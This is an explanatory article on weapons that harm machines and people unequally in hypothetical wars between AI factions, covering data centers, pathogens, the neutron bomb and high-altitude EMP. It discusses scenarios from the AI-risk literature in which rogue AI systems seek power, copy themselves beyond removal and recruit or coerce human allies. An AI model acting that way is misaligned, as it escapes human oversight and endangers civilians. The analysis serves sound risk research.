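# Weapons that harm machines and humans unequally in wars between AI systems

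## AI factions, the equipment they run on, and unequal harm

A war between AI systems would be an armed conflict in which the AI systems themselves are the parties. Each side would be an AI faction, meaning one or more AI systems that pursue shared goals and have their own equipment and possibly human helpers. AI systems have never fought such a war, so the evidence on how it would affect people comes from the physics of weapons, the record of past bombing, and arguments about what such systems would have reason to do.

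Wars between states that use AI already happen, but they differ from wars between AI systems. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that autonomous weapons have reportedly been used in Libya and Ukraine. In 2026, Iran struck commercial data centers in the Gulf. People chose the enemy and the aims in these wars. The distinction would blur if a government handed those choices to a machine, so a rough test is whether people or machines decide the war's aims.

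Writers on AI risk have taken the possibility of conflict between AI systems seriously for some years. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that AI systems seeking power would compete with each other as well as with people. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, discuss how selfish incentives could bring AI agents into conflict. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, consider "a war between AI systems yielding an unsurvivable environment for humanity". They treat the warring systems as one combined system and judge it by whether people can survive it, so two AI systems that are each tolerable alone might be lethal together.

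### What an AI system runs on

An AI system is software and needs machines to run it. These machines are built around specialized chips. Racks of these machines fill large buildings called data centers. Compute is the usual word for the chips and the machines.

A traditional data center might need 20 megawatts or more, about as much as 15,000 to 20,000 American homes, according to a 2026 Modern War Institute article on data centers as military targets by Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College. AI data centers are far bigger. The *data centers* directory from the research organization Epoch AI covers 99 AI sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment, or roughly 160 megawatts per site. Cooling and other overhead add another 20 to 50 percent.

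The supplies that keep such a site running would fail at very different speeds. Electricity is the most urgent. If the grid goes down, backup power supplies take over, followed by industrial-scale generators, which run until their fuel is gone. Cooling is nearly as urgent, because almost all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, and a site without cooling soon has to shut down even if it has plenty of power. Vogt and Kollars say an AI rack draws over a hundred kilowatts, compared with five to fifteen for a conventional one. Some of the larger data centers consume up to five million gallons of water a day.

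AI factions also depend on data links. Training a large model requires keeping a dense cluster of chips synchronized, and *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) describes computing, networks and energy as so tightly coupled that nobody can design for the resilience of one without considering the others. Running a finished model is less demanding, so a faction that lost its biggest sites could perhaps keep operating on scattered machines but be unable to train a successor.

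Spare parts and chip factories (fabs) matter over a longer period. Destroying a fab would not stop any AI system that day, but it would cause harm later, when chips wore out or the enemy destroyed them and no new ones arrived. Carlsmith notes that a fab costs billions of dollars. The International Energy Agency's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) charts the bottlenecks to building data centers on a scale of years. They include gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory chips and advanced packaging, the step that joins separate chips into one unit. These delays exist in peacetime, despite heavy spending. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025, even with tightening bottlenecks* puts the capital spending of five large technology companies at more than $400 billion in 2025. A war that wrecked many sites at once would presumably make the delays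 longer.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a rogue AI would depend on human industry for its energy and hardware until robots become as dexterous and common as humans. No one knows how long that will take. Carlsmith suggests that much more of the world's infrastructure may be automated by the time AI systems are capable of seeking power in earnest.

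Despite these dependencies, an AI faction has one large advantage over an army because it can copy itself. If copies are running elsewhere, losing a data center reduces the faction's capacity but doesn't destroy it. Copies could run in many places. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute, or about half a percent per site on average. The other 56 percent was outside its coverage. Carlsmith imagines an AI with so many backups that people could not remove them all without doing something extreme, like shutting down the internet or destroying every existing computer. A rival AI would face the same difficulty.

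A backup on a disk is inert, though, until some machine runs it. That makes working compute the thing to count. It also gives an attacker a reason to look past individual buildings to whatever many of them share, and what they share is often the public grid, which keeps households, waterworks and hospitals going too. (Often, but not always: some of the largest planned campuses would have their own power stations.)

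### Direct and indirect harm

Direct harm is death or injury from the weapon's own effects, such as blast, heat, radiation or infection. It includes being crushed by a wall that a bomb knocks down. Indirect harm is death or injury that occurs because the weapon destroyed something people depend on, such as power, water, food or medical care. For example, a dialysis patient may die three weeks after an attack because the clinic has no electricity, even if the attacker didn't know the clinic existed. Indirect deaths are easy to miss because they come late, often far from the explosion, and the death certificate may list only the medical cause, such as kidney failure.

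Weapons fall into three classes according to their direct effects:

- A machine-selective weapon disables equipment at levels that leave human bodies unhurt.
- A human-selective weapon kills people at levels that leave equipment working. Pathogens and poisons are the plainest cases.
- An indiscriminate weapon does serious damage to both at similar levels, as a large bomb does.

The phrase "at levels" matters in these definitions because a label like "machine-selective" applies to a weapon only over a range of conditions. Suppose a kind of radiation ruins a circuit at one unit of exposure and injures a person at a hundred. The weapon is machine-selective between one and a hundred units and indiscriminate above that. Since exposure usually falls with distance, the same weapon can be indiscriminate near the point of attack and machine-selective farther away.

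The labels also don't cover indirect harm. A weapon that cannot injure anyone directly may still stop the pumps that supply a city with water.

### A measure that counts twice

A simple way to measure unequal harm is to compare the share of the enemy's working compute that a weapon destroys with the share of nearby people that it kills. Both shares are measured on the day of the attack and again a year later.

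The count of lost compute should exclude anything the enemy has repaired or replaced by the end of the year, and include machines that survived the attack but stand idle for lack of power. The death count can only rise over the year, and it should exclude deaths that would have happened in an ordinary year. "Nearby" should mean the same area in both counts, and that area should include everyone whose power, water or hospital the weapon can affect, because a small circle around the data center would miss most of the indirect deaths.

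Dividing one share by the other to get a single score would hide how much damage a weapon did, because a weapon that broke one server and killed nobody would look perfect.

The following example applies the measure to two hypothetical weapons, using invented numbers. A faction keeps all its compute in a region of one million people. Its rival can use a blast weapon, which wrecks data centers and the streets around them, or a blackout weapon, which burns out electronics and grid equipment across the region but directly injures almost no one.

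| Invented weapon | When counted | Compute out of action | People killed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blast | Same day | 60% | 0.2% (2,000) |
| Blast | After a year | 50% | 0.25% (2,500) |
| Blackout | Same day | 60% | 0.001% (10) |
| Blackout | After a year | 70% | 3% (30,000) |

The two weapons remove the same amount of compute on the day of the attack. The blast weapon kills 200 times as many people that day, but a year later the blackout weapon has killed 12 times as many as the blast weapon. Counting only first-day deaths therefore makes the blackout weapon look more humane than it is. After the blast, most of the region still had electricity and open hospitals, so few more people died, and the faction replaced some of its machines. After the blackout, clean water and refrigerated medicine ran short for months, and the machines that had survived the attack also shut down once the generators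 ran out of fuel.

The reversal depends almost entirely on how long repairs take. If crews had restored the grid within a week, the blackout weapon might have ended the year with a few hundred deaths and kept its better ranking. The wait for a replacement transformer therefore affects how lethal a weapon is. The example shows only that the ranking can reverse. Determining which real weapons would reverse it requires evidence from physics and history.

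The table also shows that, judged on compute alone, the blackout weapon is the better choice for the attacker after a year, at 70 percent against 50. A faction that counted only its rival's machines would choose it without considering the 30,000 deaths.

### The argument in four premises

That worry generalizes into an argument:

1. Factions attack what their rivals depend on.
2. Pathogens and poisons do not destroy that.
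3. The weapons that do destroy it also harm people, directly or indirectly.
4. Factions that do not value people have little reason to avoid this harm.

If all four premises hold, people may suffer heavily in a war between AI systems even if no side targets them. Each premise is open to at least one reasonable objection.

Data centers are tempting targets for an AI faction that wants to attack what its rivals depend on. Vogt and Kollars describe them as large, fixed and expensive sites that rely on local power, water and data links, each of which an enemy can attack separately. But a faction can also deprive a rival of compute by seizing it. Carlsmith lists hacking into computers and taking over automated infrastructure among the ways an AI might gain power. A captured data center is worth much more than a ruined one, so a faction with the skill to seize its rival's machines would want them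 intact. Factions therefore have the most reason to destroy equipment that they cannot capture or fear they could not hold.

Carlsmith points out in a footnote that AI systems may be immune to attacks that harm people in a military conflict, including biological weapons. A virus can't damage a chip, but it can harm the technicians who replace the chip. As long as the dependence that Bengio and colleagues describe persists, killing a rival's workforce would eventually stop its machines. This is a gap in the argument today, but it is narrower than it looks, because a contagious disease would be hard to keep away from the attacker's own workers. The gap would shrink further as robots took over the work.

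A second gap in the argument may last longer. Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that rogue AI systems and human-controlled ones will exist at the same time. If one faction takes orders from people, it depends on them, and its rival has a reason to target them. The argument is therefore strongest when neither faction is under human direction.

The premise that weapons which destroy compute must also harm people is the one that evidence can do most to settle. Critch and Krueger give a general reason to expect this. Humans need a narrow set of physical conditions to survive (breathable air, liquid water, digestible food, tolerable temperature and radiation), while engineers can already build machines that work under the ocean, in space and on Mars. But their conclusion is about AI powerful enough to transform the whole Earth unstoppably, and a limited war over data centers might fall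 far short of that. A Mars rover is also a poor model for a data center. Today's AI hardware is in one respect more fragile than people, who can survive a week without electricity, while a rack of chips stops running within a second. A war could in principle stop the machines with power cuts too brief or too local to kill many people. Evidence is needed to show how far real weapons allow such precision.

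*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) disputes the premise about indifference, concluding that competition among several AI systems would probably be safer for humans than the rule of one. An AI might deal with its rivals before turning to people, who are weaker, and people might survive between the combatants or even regain some power, like the fisherman in the Chinese proverb who profits when the snipe and the clam fight. This is a fair argument against expecting a deliberate attack on humanity. It is a much weaker argument against the danger to bystanders, because it also assumes that the factions would be busy with each other, and people would benefit only if the fighting spared the environment they depend on.

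People might also hope to build in a restraint. Carlsmith allows that developers could remove an AI's tendency to harm humans directly even if they failed to make it safe in other ways. The military theorist Ben Zweibelson opens an article on the future of war, Zweibelson (2026) in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, with a fictional story in which governments adopt a policy that no advanced AI may harm any human being. An American and a Chinese system then destroy each other within hours. They do people no direct harm, but they leave virtually all advanced technology unusable, which sets humanity back to the seventeenth century overnight. The story isn't evidence that events would go this way, but it shows that a rule against hurting people, if it covers only direct harm, permits an AI to destroy everything that keeps them alive.

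## Weapons that kill people and spare computers

A virus multiplies by taking over the machinery of living cells, and the bacteria that cause disease grow in living tissue. A server has neither, so a pathogen that landed on one would do nothing to it. Nerve agents are poisons with a similarly narrow point of attack. They disable an enzyme that the body needs to switch off signals from nerves to muscles, and the victim soon can't breathe. Nothing in a computer does that enzyme's job. (Some other chemicals and microbes do attack metals or plastics, but those are weapons against equipment.)

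All this is textbook biology, and it supports the premise about pathogens and poisons, except for factions that still need people.

### The people a faction needs

The most obvious of these people are technicians. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) describe Suncatcher, Google's proposal to run AI chips on satellites. They mention that technicians currently replace failed chips by hand, which is simple and cheap on the ground but not feasible in orbit.

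If a weapon killed a data center's technicians, the site would probably shut down at the first fault in shared equipment that needed manual repair, long before its chips wore out. A single failed cooling pump or power-supply switch can stop a whole building. Losing the machines one by one would take much longer. If 10 percent failed each year (an invented figure) and nobody replaced them, 59 percent would still work after five years. The power stations and chip factories that supply the site also depend on workers and would probably be vulnerable in the same way.

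A faction might also need people as soldiers, suppliers or legal cover. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky writes that AI systems hostile to humanity could recruit human allies through deception, threats or genuine promises. The allies would rent servers and buy property in their own names, making an AI headquarters hard for the authorities to notice. A rival faction that noticed the headquarters could cripple the operation by killing the allies, at least until the AI found new ones or could defend the site itself.

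Contamination can close a site to people without killing anyone. If a long-lasting poison or hardy spores covered a data center, the machines would keep running, but technicians could enter only in protective suits, and repairs would slow down or stop. An attacker that wanted the site for itself would gain little if it relied on human workers, but it could move in if it had robots.

All these attacks target people because they are useful to the enemy. An AI that values human lives for their own sake has a further weakness, because a rival can also threaten people the AI has no practical need for. Karnofsky imagines AI systems using threats to make political leaders and company heads cooperate. A threat against a city could work the same way on an AI that cared what happened to the city, but not on an indifferent one. Building AI systems that care about people is one way to try to protect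 them, but the more such a system cares, the more its enemies gain by taking people hostage. It might still be much better for people than an indifferent system, but its concern for them would not be enough to keep them out of the war.

### Human fragility

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano treats this weakness as part of the broader question of whether humans could compete successfully with AI systems that don't share their goals. He starts with a world in which such "unaligned" AI controls 1 percent of resources and humans control the other 99 percent. One might hope that humans would then decide how roughly 99 percent of the universe's resources eventually get used.

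The argument for that hope comes from Jessica Taylor. Picture the human side as 99 separate groups, each a match for the unaligned AI in resources and skill. None of the 100 players has an edge over the others, so each can expect an equal share of influence in the end, and humans together get 99 percent. The argument is called "strategy-stealing" because the groups can copy any clever strategy the AI finds.

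Human fragility is one way the two sides can become unequal. An unaligned AI could release a deadly pathogen without harming itself, whereas humans who did the same would kill only humans. Giving the humans AI helpers as capable as the enemy wouldn't make the sides equal, because only the human side would need to keep people alive.

The resources used to defend against disease matter mainly when the two sides are closely matched. Suppose that protecting people takes a third of the human side's resources. If humans started with 99 percent of all resources, they would have 66 units left to compete with against the AI's one, and their expected share would barely fall, to 98.5 percent. If they started with half, they would have 33 units against 50, and their expected share would fall to 40 percent. A successful attack is dangerous at any split, since a pathogen that killed everyone would reduce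 the human share to zero even from 99 percent.

Christiano also remarks that machines rely on complex infrastructure, which may make them more vulnerable than people. People can grow food and raise children with simple tools, while AI systems need steady power and working chip factories. A war that destroyed industry could therefore leave some humans alive and no AI systems running.

People are more vulnerable than machines to a pathogen, but machines are probably more vulnerable to the loss of industry. Even if humanity outlasted the machines, most people could still die, because billions depend on industry for their food.

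Christiano's argument is about a conflict between humans and AI. In a war between AI factions, humans' vulnerability to these weapons gives one side an advantage only if its rival needs people or cares about them.

### What changes as robots replace workers

A faction that had automated 90 percent of its work would probably still be less than 90 percent safe from a pathogen. If robots did everything except repair transformers, an epidemic among the repair crews could still stop the faction, though it would take longer. The faction would be fully immune only once robots took over the last essential job, or once it had enough spare equipment to last until they did.

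Computers on satellites have to run without technicians on site. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call extra chips the simplest solution. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends further protections, including error-correcting memory, duplicate runs of critical computations and regularly saved progress. A faction could use the same methods on the ground to go without technicians for years, but it would eventually need a chip factory, and chip factories today need human workers.

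An attacker that has automated also no longer risks infecting its own workers. People may therefore be in the most danger when one faction has automated and its rival hasn't. The automated faction could then attack the rival's workforce, and a contagious agent would spread to other people. Once both had automated, they would have no military reason to kill workers, and the premise about pathogens and poisons would be true with few exceptions. The main exception would be using these weapons to coerce an AI system that still cared about people.

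### The neutron bomb

The neutron bomb, officially called the enhanced radiation weapon, is a nuclear weapon that governments built to kill people with less blast. In an ordinary nuclear explosion, the first burst of gamma rays and neutrons carries only about 3 percent of the energy, according to *Initial Nuclear Radiation*, a chapter on the effects of nuclear weapons. A neutron bomb releases about a third of its energy or more this way.

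The neutron bomb was meant to stop tanks. As John Correll recounts in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Neutron Bomb* (2017), NATO could not match the tank armies of the Soviet Union and its allies, so it planned to use small nuclear weapons against them if its other defenses failed. Those weapons would have exploded in West Germany, which NATO was defending. Few people could be confident that NATO would use them, and the Soviet Union could doubt it too. Neutron warheads were expected to kill tank crews through armor that protected them from blast and heat, while doing less damage to nearby towns. They would also leave little lasting radioactivity, so troops could return within hours.

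Neutron warheads do less damage to property than ordinary ones, but the claim that they spare it was an exaggeration. In *The Neutron Bomb* (1979), Vincent Bristow, a US Air Force major who favored the weapon, compared a one-kiloton neutron warhead with a ten-kiloton ordinary one. He chose those sizes because they produce nearly the same radiation at ground zero, the point directly below the explosion. The areas in the table are calculated from his distances.

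| | Neutron warhead, 1 kiloton | Ordinary warhead, 10 kilotons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blast and heat damage extends to | 0.5 mile | 1.5 miles |
| Casualties extend to | 0.75 mile | 1.5 miles |
| Area damaged | 0.8 square miles | 7.1 square miles |
| Area with casualties | 1.8 square miles | 7.1 square miles |

The neutron warhead damages a ninth of the area that the larger weapon does, which matters for a town at the edge of a battle. But it damages 44 percent of the area in which it causes casualties, so it harms people without causing that damage only in a ring between half a mile and three-quarters of a mile from the center. Inside that ring it acts like any other nuclear bomb, and Bristow saw little difference between the two weapons there.

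A bigger neutron bomb would lose even the ring where radiation kills people beyond the reach of the blast. Air absorbs neutrons, so their range grows more slowly than the blast's as the explosion gets larger. *A Neutron Bomb Is Not A Death Ray* (2024), written by a former Los Alamos staff member for Lawyers, Guns & Money, quotes a 1984 reference book that puts the limit at about one kiloton, above which radiation doesn't kill much farther out than the blast destroys. One kiloton is still some 90 times the yield of the MOAB, one of the largest conventional bombs. The same book gives a lethal radius of about 700 meters, well short of Bristow's three-quarters of a mile (1,200 meters), presumably because stopping a tank crew at once takes a far larger dose than killing a person over several weeks.

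Before the public heard of the weapon, officials had discussed it inside NATO, and the US secretary of state had reported no objections from the allies (van Dijk 2015, *Prelude to the Euromissile Crisis*). Then, on June 6, 1977, the *Washington Post* published a story by Walter Pincus headlined "Neutron Killer Warhead Buried in ERDA Budget". (ERDA was the agency that developed American nuclear weapons.) Pincus described a weapon designed to kill people rather than destroy installations, a description easily simplified to a bomb that kills people and spares buildings.

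Critics found that idea perverse. Isaac Asimov wrote that such a weapon would appeal to people who "worry about property and hold life cheap", and Soviet propaganda called it the capitalist bomb. In a *New York Times* satire quoted in *The Neutron Warhead*, a dying victim thanks the Americans for leaving his books and paintings untouched. In August 1977 Americans favored building the bomb by 44 percent to 37 percent, but by 1978 opposition had risen to 47 percent.

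Defenders replied that critics should have compared the neutron bomb with the ordinary fission bomb. Harold Agnew, whose article is discussed in Arms Control Wonk's *Neutron Letter Bombs* (2012), thought that even opponents of nuclear weapons would have preferred the neutron bomb if someone had explained the facts properly. Bristow argued that if it is immoral to kill a man and leave his property intact, it doesn't follow that killing him and destroying the property is moral. This seems a sound answer to the charge of loving property more than people, but it doesn't address the doubts that Time reported among scientists, who could only guess at the long-term effects of mild neutron doses on civilians.

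The better objection was that commanders would be more willing to use a less destructive nuclear weapon. A commander who would hesitate to flatten a German town might fire a neutron shell, and the war would then be nuclear. Bristow conceded that this had merit, but answered that such a weapon makes a more believable threat because commanders are more willing to use it, and so makes war less likely.

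President Carter put off production of neutron warheads in April 1978. His *Enhanced Radiation Weapons Statement by the President* (Carter, 1978) tied the final decision to Soviet restraint and kept open the option of adding the neutron components later. President Reagan ordered production in 1981 but kept the warheads in the United States, and the government scrapped them after the Cold War. The army never fired one at a tank. The only neutron warhead that the United States put into service before the controversy was deployed for a few months on an anti-missile system, where its purpose was to disable incoming warheads.

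The argument about ease of use applies to AI factions too. If a faction wanted to capture a data center, a weapon that killed the guards and spared the chips would be more useful than one that wrecked the building. Radiation could do this only if the chips survived a dose that killed the guards.

### How much radiation people and chips can take

Absorbed dose is the radiation energy absorbed per kilogram of material. Doctors usually measure it in grays (Gy) and chip engineers in rads. One gray is 100 rads. The usual measure of lethality for people is the dose that kills half of those exposed within 60 days. ORISE, a US institute that trains doctors to treat radiation injuries, puts this at about 3.5 to 4 Gy for healthy young adults without treatment, and PNNL's *Health Impacts from Acute Radiation Exposure* (2003) gives around 4.5 Gy with minimal medical care. A round figure of 4 Gy is accurate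 enough for this section.

The Suncatcher team put one of Google's Trillium AI chips and its host server in a proton beam to test whether they could survive in orbit. The converted results follow.

| Dose | In rads | Compared with 4 Gy | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 Gy | 400 | 1 | Kills about half of untreated people |
| 7.5 Gy | 750 | 1.9 times | Expected total for a chip over five years in orbit |
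| 20 Gy | 2,000 | 5 times | Irregularities begin in tests of the chip's memory |
| 150 Gy | 15,000 | 37.5 times | Highest dose tested, with no permanent failure from accumulated dose |

The memory began to malfunction at about five times the dose that kills half the people who receive it, and the rest of the chip still worked at more than 37 times that dose. The 37-fold figure comes from a single chip and is a minimum because the test stopped there.

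The chips kept working, but they made mistakes. The team saw roughly one silent error, meaning a wrong result that nothing flags, for every 17 rads. The host server crashed or rebooted about once per 450 rads because of its processor and once per 400 because of its memory. At 400 rads, a dose that would kill about half the people in the room, that makes about 24 silent errors per chip and two server crashes or reboots. A large training run would have to go back to its last saved state, but the machines could restart.

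The comparison is fair only for radiation that arrives at a moderate rate. At its strongest, the beam delivered 1,000 rads a minute, so it took 24 seconds to reach 4 Gy. The gamma rays from a nuclear explosion can arrive at a hundred million rads per second or more, at least six million times faster. A burst like that drives unwanted currents through every part of a chip at once, whereas a single particle disturbs one point in a circuit. NAVSEA, the US Navy's engineering command, says these currents are brief but can have permanent effects. One is latch-up, in which a stray current path switches on inside the chip and stays on, sometimes until it burns the chip out. A burst could therefore destroy a chip at a total dose that it would easily survive if spread over several minutes.

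The rate of exposure also matters for people. According to the CDC's *Acute Radiation Syndrome*, acute radiation sickness follows a high dose to most of the body in a very short time, usually minutes. The 7.5 Gy that a chip would collect over five years in orbit would probably kill a person who received it in an afternoon. If the same dose were spread over five years, the body would have time to repair much of the damage, though the risk of cancer would rise.

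Neutrons also damage chips by knocking atoms out of place in the silicon crystal. Absorbed dose is a poor measure of this damage because it mostly reflects the energy that frees electric charge. Silicon also absorbs less energy from fast neutrons than flesh does, since flesh is full of hydrogen. Most displaced atoms stay displaced, whereas charge trapped in a chip can leak away over time. The protons in Google's test displace some atoms too, but the test was not designed to imitate a neutron bomb, so the 37-fold margin cannot be assumed to apply to one.

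Even if the chips survived, a neutron bomb would be a clumsy way to take over a data center. A person standing outdoors about 1,350 meters from a one-kiloton burst would receive roughly 6 Gy and probably die within weeks. Thirty centimeters of concrete cuts the neutron dose about tenfold, so a technician behind a wall that thick at that distance would receive about 0.6 Gy, below the 1 to 2 Gy at which PNNL says radiation sickness begins. To kill the technician, the attacker would have to detonate the bomb much closer, where the blast would start to wreck the building the attacker wanted to keep.

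## Electromagnetic pulse from high-altitude nuclear explosions

An electromagnetic pulse (EMP) is a burst of electromagnetic energy that induces damaging voltages and currents in electronics and long power lines. The most far-reaching artificial pulses come from nuclear weapons that explode above the atmosphere. These pulses can disable equipment more than a thousand kilometers away, while people below the explosion feel nothing. A high-altitude explosion is therefore roughly the opposite of a neutron bomb and the closest real equivalent of the invented blackout weapon in the first section.

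### How the explosion makes a pulse

The nuclear reactions in a bomb give off gamma rays. Savage, Gilbert and Radasky (2010), in *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and Its Impact*, trace the strongest part of the pulse to these rays, for explosions more than about 30 kilometers up. It forms in four steps:

1. The gamma rays travel outward at the speed of light. Those heading down meet very little air until they are about 40 kilometers above the ground.
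2. There they strike air molecules and knock electrons loose, mostly in the direction the rays were already going.
3. The Earth's magnetic field bends the paths of these fast electrons, and electrons that change direction give off radio waves.
4. The radio waves keep pace with the gamma rays, since both move at the speed of light. Each newly freed electron adds its wave to the front as it passes, and the contributions build up into one sharp pulse.

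The field on the ground peaks within a few nanoseconds. Savage and colleagues warn that popular accounts often judge the threat by the bomb's yield, which matters much less here than it does for blast. Electrons that the explosion frees from air molecules free others, making the air conductive, which damps the field. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) puts the maximum field at around 50,000 volts per meter.

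The pulse reaches everything in the line of sight of the explosion. An explosion at a height of 100 kilometers exposes 4 million square kilometers, according to the EMP Commission's *Critical National Infrastructures* (2008), or about half the area of the contiguous United States. Over most of that area, the field is much weaker than its peak. Vermeer estimates that only about 100,000 square kilometers, roughly the size of Iceland, would receive more than three-quarters of the peak, and that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions.

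### The fast, intermediate and slow parts

Engineers divide the pulse into three parts, E1, E2 and E3. Most of the figures below come from Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*.

| Part | Timing | Strongest field on the ground | Equipment at risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E1 (fast) | Peaks in nanoseconds, ends within about a microsecond | 50,000 volts per meter | Computers, control systems, protective relays, communications |
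| E2 (intermediate) | 1 microsecond to 10 milliseconds | About 100 volts per meter | Little on the transmission grid; it resembles nearby lightning |
| E3 (slow) | One second to several minutes | Tens of volts per kilometer | Long power lines and the transformers they feed |

E1 does its damage through wires and other conductors. At the pulse's peak, a one-centimeter conductor picks up 500 volts, which Vermeer says could destroy small components. Longer cables pick up more. The EMP Commission, which Congress set up in 2001, calculated that 200 feet of ordinary network cable would pick up about seven times as much as 25 feet.

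E3 arises when the explosion distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and the changing field induces currents in the ground and in power lines. E3 is around a million times weaker than E1, but its voltage adds up over the length of a power line. An electric field of 20 volts per kilometer produces 4,000 volts along a 200-kilometer line. This drives a nearly steady current through transformers designed for alternating current, which saturates their iron cores. The transformers then overheat and lower the voltage of the whole grid, sometimes until it collapses. Severe solar storms affect power grids in the same way.

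### Why people feel nothing

The atmosphere absorbs the bomb's gamma rays and X-rays long before they reach the ground, and at that height there is too little air to carry a blast wave down. A study for FERC, the US energy regulator, found that people at the surface would feel no blast, shock or radiation. The electromagnetic field does reach them, but it carries very little energy. A field of 50,000 volts per meter that lasts 20 nanoseconds delivers about a tenth of a joule per square meter, as much as noon sunlight delivers in a ten-thousandth of a second. A chip can fail from that because a wire gathers the energy and feeds it into a component much thinner than a hair. Nothing in the body works that way. (Anyone who happened to be looking straight at the explosion could still suffer eye damage from the flash.)

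People who rely on medical devices are the exception. A ventilator or dialysis machine can fail because the pulse damages it or cuts its power. The Washington Examiner's *Warning* reports an estimate that a one-day national blackout would kill 574 people because emergency medical equipment would have no power. These deaths are indirect, but some would come within hours.

### The tests of 1962

On July 9, 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 kilometers above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. The pulse knocked out 36 strings of streetlights and set off burglar alarms in Honolulu, about 1,450 kilometers away.

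The explosion did more harm in space. It left fast electrons trapped in the Earth's magnetic field, and satellites passed through them repeatedly. Seven satellites failed, including Telstar, the first civilian communications satellite, according to heise online's *How the USA destroyed its Telstar 1 satellite in a nuclear test*. Google's Suncatcher proposal envisages putting compute in orbit. If AI factions ever ran much of their compute there, this effect could make a high-altitude explosion a truly machine-selective weapon, because it would ruin computers that have no people living near them. Anyone aboard a space station would still be in danger.

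That autumn the Soviet Union exploded three 300-kiloton weapons over Kazakhstan, at heights of 290, 150 and 59 kilometers. Futurescience's *Soviet Test 184* gives the effect of EMP on missile-defense radars as a major reason for the tests. The explosions reportedly damaged communications, power supplies and safety devices on the ground. Each bomb had about a fifth of Starfish Prime's yield but exploded over inhabited land with long power and telephone lines, whereas the area under Starfish Prime was mostly ocean.

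These tests show that the effect is real and reaches far, but they are a poor guide to how much would break today. Honolulu was far from where the field was strongest, and hardly anything on the ground in 1962 contained a microchip. A treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere and in space in 1963, so later evidence comes from simulators, laboratory tests and computer models.

### The Commission and the power industry

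The EMP Commission tested common control systems from power plants, pipelines and factories in a government simulator, and every system failed in some way. The failures varied even within a single device, which might have one dead port, one degraded port and one that worked normally. The simulator didn't reproduce every feature of a real pulse, so the Commission had to use judgment to make a forecast from the tests.

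The Commission concluded that parts of the grid could be out for "months to a year or more", largely because repairs would take so long. In 2008 the United States had about 2,000 transformers in the highest voltage classes. Factories worldwide made fewer than 100 a year, and a new one took nearly three years to arrive. Replacing 5 percent of the American transformers would have taken more than a year of world production. Repair crews normally come from neighboring regions, but after a pulse they might have their own blackouts to deal with. Most power plants also need outside electricity to start, which would add to the delay. The Commission thought the country could prevent most of this at reasonable cost.

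The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which is supported by utilities, reached a milder conclusion. EPRI (2017) found that a single explosion would put only a limited number of large transformers at risk of overheating. In a study of E3 alone, EPRI found that the voltage could collapse across several states or more, but no scenario brought down the whole country's grid. Its main study, in 2019, combined the early and late parts of the pulse and again found a regional blackout, with recovery taking about as long as after other large blackouts.

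That forecast of recovery assumes that utilities have already installed protection against E1. EPRI was also unsure how damaged relays would behave in a real event. (Relays switch off a line or transformer before a fault can wreck it.) The study covered only the transmission system. In *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, Randy Horton, who led the work, told the EPRI Journal that a pulse "would hit everything" and that nobody should conclude EPRI had solved the problem. Daily Energy Insider's *Oak Ridge researchers guide study of high-altitude EMP threats to power plants* describes work on one of the gaps, in which researchers combined measurements with simulations to estimate the effects on power plants.

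The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, in its *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019), objected that EPRI had assumed too few relay failures and had not modeled the worst explosions. The task force drew on nearly 200 people from the military, government, universities and industry. Both sides have an interest in their conclusions, since utilities would have to pay for new protection and the task force exists to warn about electromagnetic threats. EPRI's work on large transformers seems stronger than the Commission's, because EPRI modeled how hot the transformers would get, while the Commission reasoned mainly from how hard they are to replace. The dispute over control electronics remains unresolved.

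In a 2025 RAND paper, Vermeer asks whether a government could use EMP to stop a rogue AI. He concludes that no one can know how much damage a pulse would do to real electronics, even at peak strength, without setting one off.

### Where the 90 percent figure comes from

The best-known claim about EMP is that up to 90 percent of Americans would die within a year of an attack. The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* recounts the congressional hearing on July 10, 2008, that made the claim prominent. Representative Roscoe Bartlett described *One Second After*, a novel he had read before publication, in which 90 percent of the population is dead a year after an attack. William Graham, the chairman of the EMP Commission, accepted that a toll that high was possible.

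Later speakers gave the number more authority. Pry (2014), who had worked on the Commission's staff, told Congress that an EMP attack could kill 9 out of 10 Americans. James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, gave lawmakers two estimates, two-thirds dead or 90 percent dead, and Power Magazine quotes him attributing both to the Commission's 2008 report. Holston (2024), a paper on hypersonic weapons, attributed to the Commission's report a death toll of up to 90 percent and a blackout of four to ten years. The Commission set out the consequences in the preface to the 2008 report, where it wrote that "many people may ultimately die" and gave no percentage.

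Some reasoning does support the number. Lowell Wood, a member of the Commission, said that a blackout of more than a year would kill tens of millions of people or more, because the country would be left with only what it had in the 1880s. The United States had about 50 million people in 1880 and about 304 million in 2008. If the land could support only the earlier number, 83 percent of the population would die, which is close to the novel's figure. But this is an estimate of how many people a country without electricity could feed indefinitely. It assumes that the power never comes back and that no help arrives from abroad. It also ignores changes since 1880, such as the loss of draft horses from most farms, which would make things worse, and much better crop varieties, which would help.

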